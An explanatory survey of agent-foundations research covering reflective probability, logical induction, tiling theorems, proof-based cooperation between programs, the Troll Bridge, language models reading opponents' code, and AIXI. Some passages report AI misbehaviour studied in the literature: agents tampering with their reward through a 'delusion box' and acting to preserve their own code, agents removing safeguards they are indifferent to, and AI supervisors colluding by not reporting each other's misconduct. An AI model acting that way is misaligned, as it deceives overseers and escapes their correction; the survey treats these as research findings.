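If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.3". If the probability of G were above 0.3, the assignment would give that fact probability 1, and so give G probability 0. If it were below 0.3, the assignment would give G probability 1. So P(G) must be exactly 0.3. The assignment then gives probability 1 to "P(G) is between 0.299 and 0.301", but not to "P(G) is less than 0.3" or its negation, so no contradiction follows.

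A fixed-point argument shows that such an assignment exists. For any coherent assignment Q, let its collection be all the coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about Q. The collection is never empty, because T does not constrain P and so cannot contradict these statements. Averaging two members gives another member, since both are certain of these statements. If a sequence of assignments converges to Q, and a member of each one's collection converges to R, then R belongs to Q's collection, because the intervals exclude their endpoints. These are the main conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some Q belongs to its own collection and therefore satisfies the reflection principle.

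The argument gives no method for computing Q, and no such method can exist. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains that a program computing coherent probabilities for a theory like PA could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. For any sentence, the program could narrow down the probability until it had ruled out either 0 or 1, and it would never rule out 1 for a provable sentence or 0 for a refutable one.

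The post, which reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, constructs a reflective assignment that a computer could calculate if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will stop. The construction first searches for a proof in T that the assignment does not behave in some particular way, and if it finds one, it makes the assignment behave that way. As a result, a consistent T can't rule out any finite pattern of behaviour. The assignment is therefore of little use to an agent that reasons in T and is trying to learn something specific about its own beliefs.

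A reflective assignment also cannot give probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflection principle, because a contradiction would follow. This difficulty is similar to PA's, and it arises even though the assignment is correct about each of its own probabilities to any finite precision. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that such an assignment must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated inside the language.

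### Beliefs as market prices

Coherent probabilities also can't represent the uncertainty of an agent that hasn't yet worked out everything its beliefs imply. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for a reasoner whose beliefs about mathematics start out poor and improve over time.

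A slow deductive process runs alongside the reasoner and publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence φ. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75 percent.

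A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day t, the trader has risked at most about t/2 dollars, and it then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it can lose but no limit to how much it can gain, across all assignments of truth values that fit the theorems published so far.

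Traders can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and together they are worth at least $10.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if it computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Every trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change can't make a trader switch abruptly from buying to selling.

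Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist by building one. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders, gives each a set of budgets, and combines them with shrinking weights into a single trading firm. The firm makes unlimited gains if any of the traders could. Each day the algorithm approximates prices at which the firm would buy only shares that cost $1 and sell only shares that cost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices. The approximation is close enough to limit the firm's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars and its total gain to less than $1.

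Many good properties follow from this one condition. If a quick procedure generates an endless list of theorems, the inductor learns to give the nth theorem a high probability by day n, even if the deductive process won't find its proof until much later. The inductor also learns what its own current probabilities are. For sentences that say "my price on day n is below 80 cents", its prices converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they are above or below it.

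An inductor based on PA also comes to trust PA, within limits. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability it gives to the unrestricted sentence "PA is consistent" does not approach 1, since PA proves neither that sentence nor its negation.

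### What the inductor believes about its later beliefs

The self-trust property concerns the probability that the inductor will give to a sentence φₙ on some later day f(n). Let Iₙ be a switch that is 0 if this later probability is at or below a threshold pₙ, rises steadily just above it, and is 1 beyond a small margin. Let φₙ count as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expectation on day n. For any efficiently generated sequence of sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

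Eₙ[φₙ × Iₙ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Iₙ],

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, given that the inductor will later consider φ more than 95 percent likely, it already considers φ at least 95 percent likely, even if it now thinks φ is probably false.

In the delivery cart example, the parent needed the sentence "if my successor has proved that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take. An inductor can have a probabilistic version, "if I will later be 95 percent sure that this action is safe, then it is about 95 percent likely to be safe". It doesn't need to know which action it will later consider, or why.

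The switch must be gradual because a sharp cutoff would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), the inductor's probability for φₙ will be below 0.5". If that probability is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so the inductor should not trust its later beliefs about this sentence. With a gradual switch, it can trust its later beliefs in general and still make this exception.

The theorem has gaps that matter for safety. It describes long-run behaviour and gives no guarantee for any particular day. Because the shortfall shrinks only in absolute terms, the theorem also provides little assurance about cases that the inductor considers increasingly unlikely, which may include catastrophes. It does not restore the main advantage that Yudkowsky saw in proofs, because a small independent risk at each rewrite still accumulates, however much the agent trusts its own judgement.

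The algorithm is very slow because, to find its prices, it tries possible sets of beliefs one after another and checks each against every assignment of true or false to the traded sentences. Its exact running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and numbers, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify that order.

No logical inductor has a computable bound on how long it takes to price theorems near $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ must stay above 1 − ε if φ is provable. One could then search for a proof of φ while watching for a price that breaks this guarantee. One of the two would always turn up, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. This procedure would decide provability in PA, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting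 but ultimately impractical". It also makes no decisions, even about which questions to work on.

### Deciding without updating

Demski and colleagues study self-trust in actions rather than beliefs. An agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it would not prefer to modify that other self, given the chance. They study updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

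The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, an agent that updates on what it sees has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would want to rewrite itself to pay, so its way of deciding does not tile. A UDT agent pays because it keeps using its original probabilities (its prior).

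Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses a separate action for each observation o:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here u is the agent's utility and E is its expectation under the prior. The agent uses π* to refer to its own policy, so the condition means "I take action a when I observe o".

This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise, and it knows these payoffs in both rounds. Let q be its prior probability that it presses green in the other round. Green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so green is better only if q is more than one third. At q = 0.2, green is worth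 $2 and red $4, so the agent presses red in both rounds and gets $5.

Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π).

It compares green–green at $10, red–red at $5 and the two mixed policies at $0, and presses green both times.

The button problem also gives the UDT 1.0 agent a reason to modify itself. Suppose that in the first round it can press green and rewire itself to press green in the second round. This option is worth $10, while pressing red is worth $4. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore exclude such cases by assumption.

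### Three tiling theorems

Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1. For each policy that includes self-modification, Demski and colleagues define an effective policy with the same outward behaviour. For example, if the original policy has a robot rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the effective policy has it pretend to do so and then take the actions that the rewiring would have forced. Under the fairness assumption, the two policies have the same expected utility, so a self-modifying policy can't be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

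The theorem depends entirely on fairness and involves hardly any trust, because a single calculation settles every action in advance. It violates what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a tiling result must allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its successor will do and has to rely on the successor's general properties.

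UDT 1.0 is more promising here because it makes each choice while uncertain about the others. Theorem 2 uses fairness and Policy Coordination to show that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Policy Coordination assumes that if one policy is at least as good as another, each of its actions also looks at least as good. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to modify itself at some observation. By fairness, its effective policy is just as good as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation then looks at least as good as the modification. But this action doesn't modify the agent, which contradicts the strict preference. The button problem violates Policy Coordination because green–green is the better policy, while green alone looks worse than red.

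Because Policy Coordination nearly assumes the conclusion, Theorem 3 replaces it with five narrower assumptions, so that the agent has to reason about how it makes decisions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying a later choice is worth the same as only pretending to, given that the later choice would be the same anyway.
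- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best pair of actions" as it would from that action if it knew which one it was.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the best later action considered alone is also the later action in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, although it needn't know which action the rule will select.

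The proof compares modifying a later choice with leaving it alone. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth no more than the best pair of a present and a later action. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least that much if it makes its best present choice and later takes whichever action belongs to that pair. By Action Coordination, UDT 1.0 would select that same later action, and by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will take the action UDT 1.0 selects. So it can expect to do just as well without the modification.

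The Action Coordination assumption excludes the button problem when q is below one third, because red is then the best second press on its own, but green is part of the best pair. When q is higher, the assumption holds. An earlier variant of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, assumes instead that the best action elsewhere never changes when the agent learns one of its choices. This excludes the button problem for every q, because the best press always depends on the other one.

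Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that lets the agent go from a specific action to an abstract description of one, is very demanding. Suppose a chess program's full calculation would give its best move an 80 percent chance of winning. Before calculating, the program might reasonably estimate its chances at 60 percent. The assumption requires an estimate of at least 80 percent, so the program must know how good its move will be before it knows what the move is. Demski and colleagues concede that this is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

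They acknowledge other weaknesses. They expect to relax the severe limits on self-modification, but some will probably remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. The proof also needs expectations about the agent's own expectations. Christiano's framework could make sense of these without contradiction, but nobody can compute it.

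All three theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so an agent that is indifferent to a safeguard may still remove it. The theorems also hold for any utility function, so an agent that gives no weight to people on the stairs has no more reason to modify itself than one that does.

### Adding limits on computation

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed and studying how capable an agent can become under that constraint. Defenders of tiling reply that such training might produce inner agents with their own preferences about self-improvement, and that nobody knows how to rule this out.

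Demski and colleagues propose to build on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that always followed the commitments it would have made at the start would therefore be following nearly arbitrary judgements.

Demski and colleagues instead want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the way UDT 1.1 treats evidence in a variant of counterfactual mugging. In this variant, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them, and it pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the ones it saw and pays. The agent thus uses the evidence exactly when Omega takes it into account in its prediction.

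That requires a definition of what such an agent observes when it thinks. They suggest its complete list of current beliefs, but a sentence stating the whole list is longer than any sentence a logical inductor has assigned a probability so far. Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction addresses this by adding rules for the probabilities of very long sentences, so that each day's change in probabilities counts as an ordinary update on new evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further rules of this kind would let them adapt UDT 1.0 to agents with limited computation. They expect the resulting tiling theorems to be more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

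## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from approving its successors, but it also lets two programs cooperate when each can read the other's code. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so game theory predicts that two rational players who meet once will both defect, although both would score more if they both cooperated.

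In the open-source version, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example, which goes back to the 1980s, is a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other. If one player submits any other program instead, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1.

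In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and object that it is brittle, because renaming a single variable can turn cooperation into mutual defection. Running the opponent's code to see what it does also fails when both programs do it, because they simulate each other forever.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with any program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

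When FairBot plays another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. To cover two different implementations, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from reading the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
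3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Line 4 has the same form as the sentence the tiling parent needed but could not prove. Here, line 4 follows directly from the code, because the programs cooperate whenever they find the right proof.

The argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different theories, provided that both theories prove everything in some shared theory to which Löb's theorem applies. For example, a FairBot that assumes PA is consistent cooperates with one that assumes PA is inconsistent. The result therefore applies to every implementation of FairBot's decision rule, but not to programs that follow other rules.

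### PrudentBot and modal agents

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and earns 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example, in which a person with a cold is in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so it is in effect a CooperateBot. Even so, nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

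PrudentBot, an improvement on FairBot, cooperates with an opponent only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger theory to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because doing so would prove its own consistency.

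FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether it is provable that its opponent behaves in certain ways towards it or towards simpler modal agents. A computer can use provability logic to calculate how any two modal agents will play against each other, without searching for proofs.

The calculation uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, a sentence counts as provable in PA if it holds at every lower level. Nothing lies below level 0, so every sentence counts as provable there, even 0 = 1. For PA+1, the rule is the same except that it ignores level 0. Each move depends only on lower levels, so the computer can fill in the moves from the bottom up. After finitely many levels they stop changing, and the move that remains is the one the program actually makes. These are the moves of the first program in each pair:

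| Pair | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, FairBot would therefore fail the check from level 1 on, and the two would end up defecting against each other.

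PrudentBot also needs to check how its opponent acts against DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent's choice depends only on how the opponent acts toward it, and the agent provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates back, just as CooperateBot does, so the agent must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

No modal agent is best against every opponent. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. The problem is worse in other games, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, either player can secure an even chance by tossing the coin. But *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that whatever mixture of modal agents one player submits, the other has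 a reply that wins almost every time.

### Limits on proof length

FairBot as defined above may search for a proof forever. A practical version would try only proofs of at most k symbols and defect if none worked. It is not obvious that two such programs would cooperate, because each must prove within k symbols that the other's search succeeds, and retracing that search would take far more than k symbols.

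Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two FairBots with limit k cooperate once k is large enough. In this theorem, □ₘA means "A has a proof of at most m symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let f(k) be the length limit that applies for that k. If f grows fast enough and PA proves, for all large enough k, that □ₘp(k) → p(k) with m = f(k), then PA proves p(k) for all large enough k.

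The limit f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k) for every constant c, where E(n) is the number of symbols needed to prove that a given n-symbol proof exists. The logarithm appears because the number k has about log k digits, so turning a general proof about all k into a proof about one particular k takes roughly c log k symbols. The limit must also be large enough for a proof that this shorter proof exists.

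For FairBot, f(k) is k. If E(n) is n³, the requirement holds, because k eventually exceeds (c log k)³ for any c. If E(n) were 2ⁿ, the requirement would fail, because 2 to the power of c log₂ k is kᶜ, which k does not outgrow.

Critch also proved that two programs with different designs cooperate if each one cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that the other will. The limit on proof length grows with the length of the opponent's code, and the result holds once both programs' limits are high enough.

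The bound makes the search finite, but the search is still slow because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They noted that the computations could be enormous and that it is artificial to assume the programs exchange code with perfect reliability.

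*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) checks the bounded theory in Lean. It calls the bounded FairBot "DupocBot", for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compares it with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.

Two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them throughout both programs therefore swaps the outcome. This swap turns two DupocBots, which cooperate, into two CupodBots, which must then defect. By the same symmetry, DupocBot and CupodBot must make opposite moves when they play each other. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot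 cooperates. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left this problem open in 2022.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation. His lemma concerns a theory T and a sentence x: if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T also proves x. Under that supposition, T proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which holds whatever x says.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by the basic rules for □.
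3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the supposition.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because T has just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it proves it will cooperate, it does. The lemma says that if the group cooperates whenever it can prove itself trustworthy in this sense, then it cooperates.

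*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses Payor's lemma to show that three agents will cooperate, even though their theories may differ. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that, if all three can prove everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. The argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, the proof of Payor's Lemma needs neither a specially built self-referential sentence nor the step from □A to □□A, which fails for probabilities. Researchers therefore hope to use the lemma for agents that are uncertain about each other. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* presents a version for probabilities, but its author now stands by only "some of the core intuitions". *Payor's Lemma*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, still describes such a version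 as a possibility.

Payor is dissatisfied with cooperation by Löb's theorem. He wants an agent to work out how its choice affects its opponent, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and choose it for that reason. FairBot's code doesn't refer to payoffs. But agents that choose actions by proving their consequences have had problems too.

### Spurious proofs and the Troll Bridge

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof in PA that taking the $5 leads to a higher payoff than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The agent ends up taking the $5, even though the rule seems sensible.

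Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose PA proves S. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S is provable, S is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

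Researchers call this a spurious proof. The usual remedy is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. A consistent theory then can't prove in advance that the agent will reject an action, so no proof in that theory can rely on the rejection to show that the action would turn out badly.

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits all of its results to Eisenstat, shows that agents with this protection can still go wrong. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or stay for 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if there is a tie.

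Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument within PA runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing has some better payoff, such as +10.
3. PA can check the agent's computation, so it also proves that the agent crosses. PA then proves that the payoff is both −10 and +10, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent does get −10.
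5. So if PA proves X, then X is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. This is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof, because it can't prove that PA is consistent, but its certainty that the bridge would blow up is strange.

When the agent reasons with probabilities, the decision not to cross itself becomes a mistake. Consider an agent that normally maximises expected utility but crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, which is a version of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion, so it refuses to cross instead of weighing a small risk against a gain of 10 points, as one would expect. It refuses even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion. An agent based on logical induction may cross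 safely many times, collecting 10 points each time, until it discovers the proof and stops.

A commenter on the post defended the original agent, arguing that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has in effect proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees that giving up the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but wrongly rejects the move on the grounds that only bad players give up their queens and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. The defence is somewhat plausible for an agent that needs proof before it acts, but it doesn't justify the probabilistic agent's behaviour, since that agent could accept the risk.

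Demski does not claim that such cases are common, and an agent that learns by trial and error without reasoning logically about itself can avoid the Troll Bridge problem. The theoretical difficulty is that spurious proofs can lead an agent without the chicken rule to reject good actions, while the Troll Bridge argument goes through for an agent that follows the rule. Researchers have not agreed on how an agent should reason about actions it will not take.

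### Language models as readers of code

Proof played little part when people first tried these games. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three programs didn't use it and played at random. Later work returned to simulation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that run the opponent's code but have a small probability of acting without running it, which guarantees that mutual simulation eventually stops.

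Language models can also predict an opponent's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2 percent when random strings replaced every name in the code, so it was not relying mainly on descriptive names. But this task is much easier than FairBot's, because the opponent doesn't react to anything.

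In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, each copy saw the other's code and rewrote its own. Each pairing had ten runs of ten matches. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do substantially better than their opponents.

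The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Repetition alone can sustain that kind of cooperation, so the experiment gives little evidence about single encounters, where FairBot's proof matters most. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that they did not use formal verification.

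Glass replaced code with short documents in plain English. In each round, a language model decides whether one player shares 60 units equally or keeps them all, by applying that player's document to the other player's. Glass tested nine strategies in all 81 ordered pairs, including each strategy with itself. Two other models agreed with the original judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 97.5 and 96.3 percent of the decisions.

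The winner was Mirror, a plain-English FairBot that shares only with players that would share with it. It scored 59.06, compared with 48.08 for a strategy that always shares and 40.43 for one that never does. The runner-up scored 59.01 and, like PrudentBot, took from players that share with everyone. It scored slightly lower than Mirror because another strategy, much like TrollBot, punished it for this. These rankings depend heavily on which nine strategies took part.

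Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBot, but when Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its document. The judge chose sharing, but the rules also allow another model to choose taking.

Real systems usually have less information about each other than these programs do. Duclaux and colleagues study players that see only partial information about the opponent's program. They prove that if both players can change their moves without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs does not prevent this if the program can tell the tests from the real game. In their simulations, cooperation rose as the programs got more information about each other. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that supervise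 one another, where the equivalent of mutual cooperation is an agreement not to report each other's misconduct.

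## Proofs about ideal learning agents such as AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known mathematical ideal of an agent that learns how the world works by acting in it. It has unlimited computing power and assumes only that some program generates its environment. Researchers have proved several safety-relevant results about it, many of them unfavourable.

### How AIXI chooses an action

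At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of any series of percepts in response to a series of actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI through a mixture ξ of environments:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

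The sum runs over every environment that a program can compute (more precisely, every one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν in a chosen programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110 bits.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write out the choice of action in full. With a lifetime of m steps, it is

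aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ),

where the sums range over the percepts eₜ to eₘ, and the maximums over the actions aₜ₊₁ to aₘ. The right-hand end multiplies the total reward of one possible future by its probability. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum assumes that the agent will make the best choice when it gets there. The argmax then picks the present action with the highest result. The formula needs no separate rule for learning, because the past percepts are part of it. If the delivery cart drives right from square 1 and observes that it is on square 2, every environment that ruled this out drops out of the sum.

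AIXI is general because its formula doesn't refer to any particular task. It also doesn't assume that the environment repeats itself or that the agent can undo its mistakes. Hutter proved that AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards converge to the truth for the actions it takes, but its forecasts for actions it never tries may stay wrong forever.

Nobody can run AIXI, because calculating ξ means finding out which programs would produce the percepts so far, and some programs run forever without producing anything. A computer can approximate ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer. AIXI's choice is harder still to compute, because it depends on comparing such quantities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI isn't even limit computable, meaning no program can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle eventually on AIXI's behaviour.

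### Tampering with the reward

AIXI maximises the reward it receives, regardless of why it receives it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an agent much like AIXI that can control its own inputs. The agent chooses a program, and a "delusion box" applies it to everything the outside world sends before the agent sees it. For instance, if a dispatcher rewards the cart by radio, the box could replace every signal with a reward of 1.

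Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it. Setting the box to 1 is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67 percent when r is 0.5, 91 percent when r is 0.9, and 100 percent only when r is 1.

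The calculation assumes that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" instead of theorems, and some of the arguments are informal. They conclude that two other agents would also use the box. An agent whose goal is stated in terms of its observations would fake them, and an agent that wants to predict its inputs would make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, since it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself, but it might well send the cart down the stairs to see what happens.

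In a second set-up, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case where the only possible replacement is a simple program that always sets its own reward to 0. An optimal reward-seeking agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to approach the same behaviour, but don't prove that they do.

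### Priors that lock in behaviour

The weights in AIXI's mixture depend on the programming language used to measure K. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching languages adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

The proof starts with any computable policy π, such as shuttling between squares 0 and 1 forever. It then defines an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. The new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and gives ξ a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights, which are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). On a scale where perfect rewards are worth 1, departing from π is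 worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore sticks to π whenever it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it will keep shuttling for an expected value of 0.02 even if delivering parcels would earn 1.

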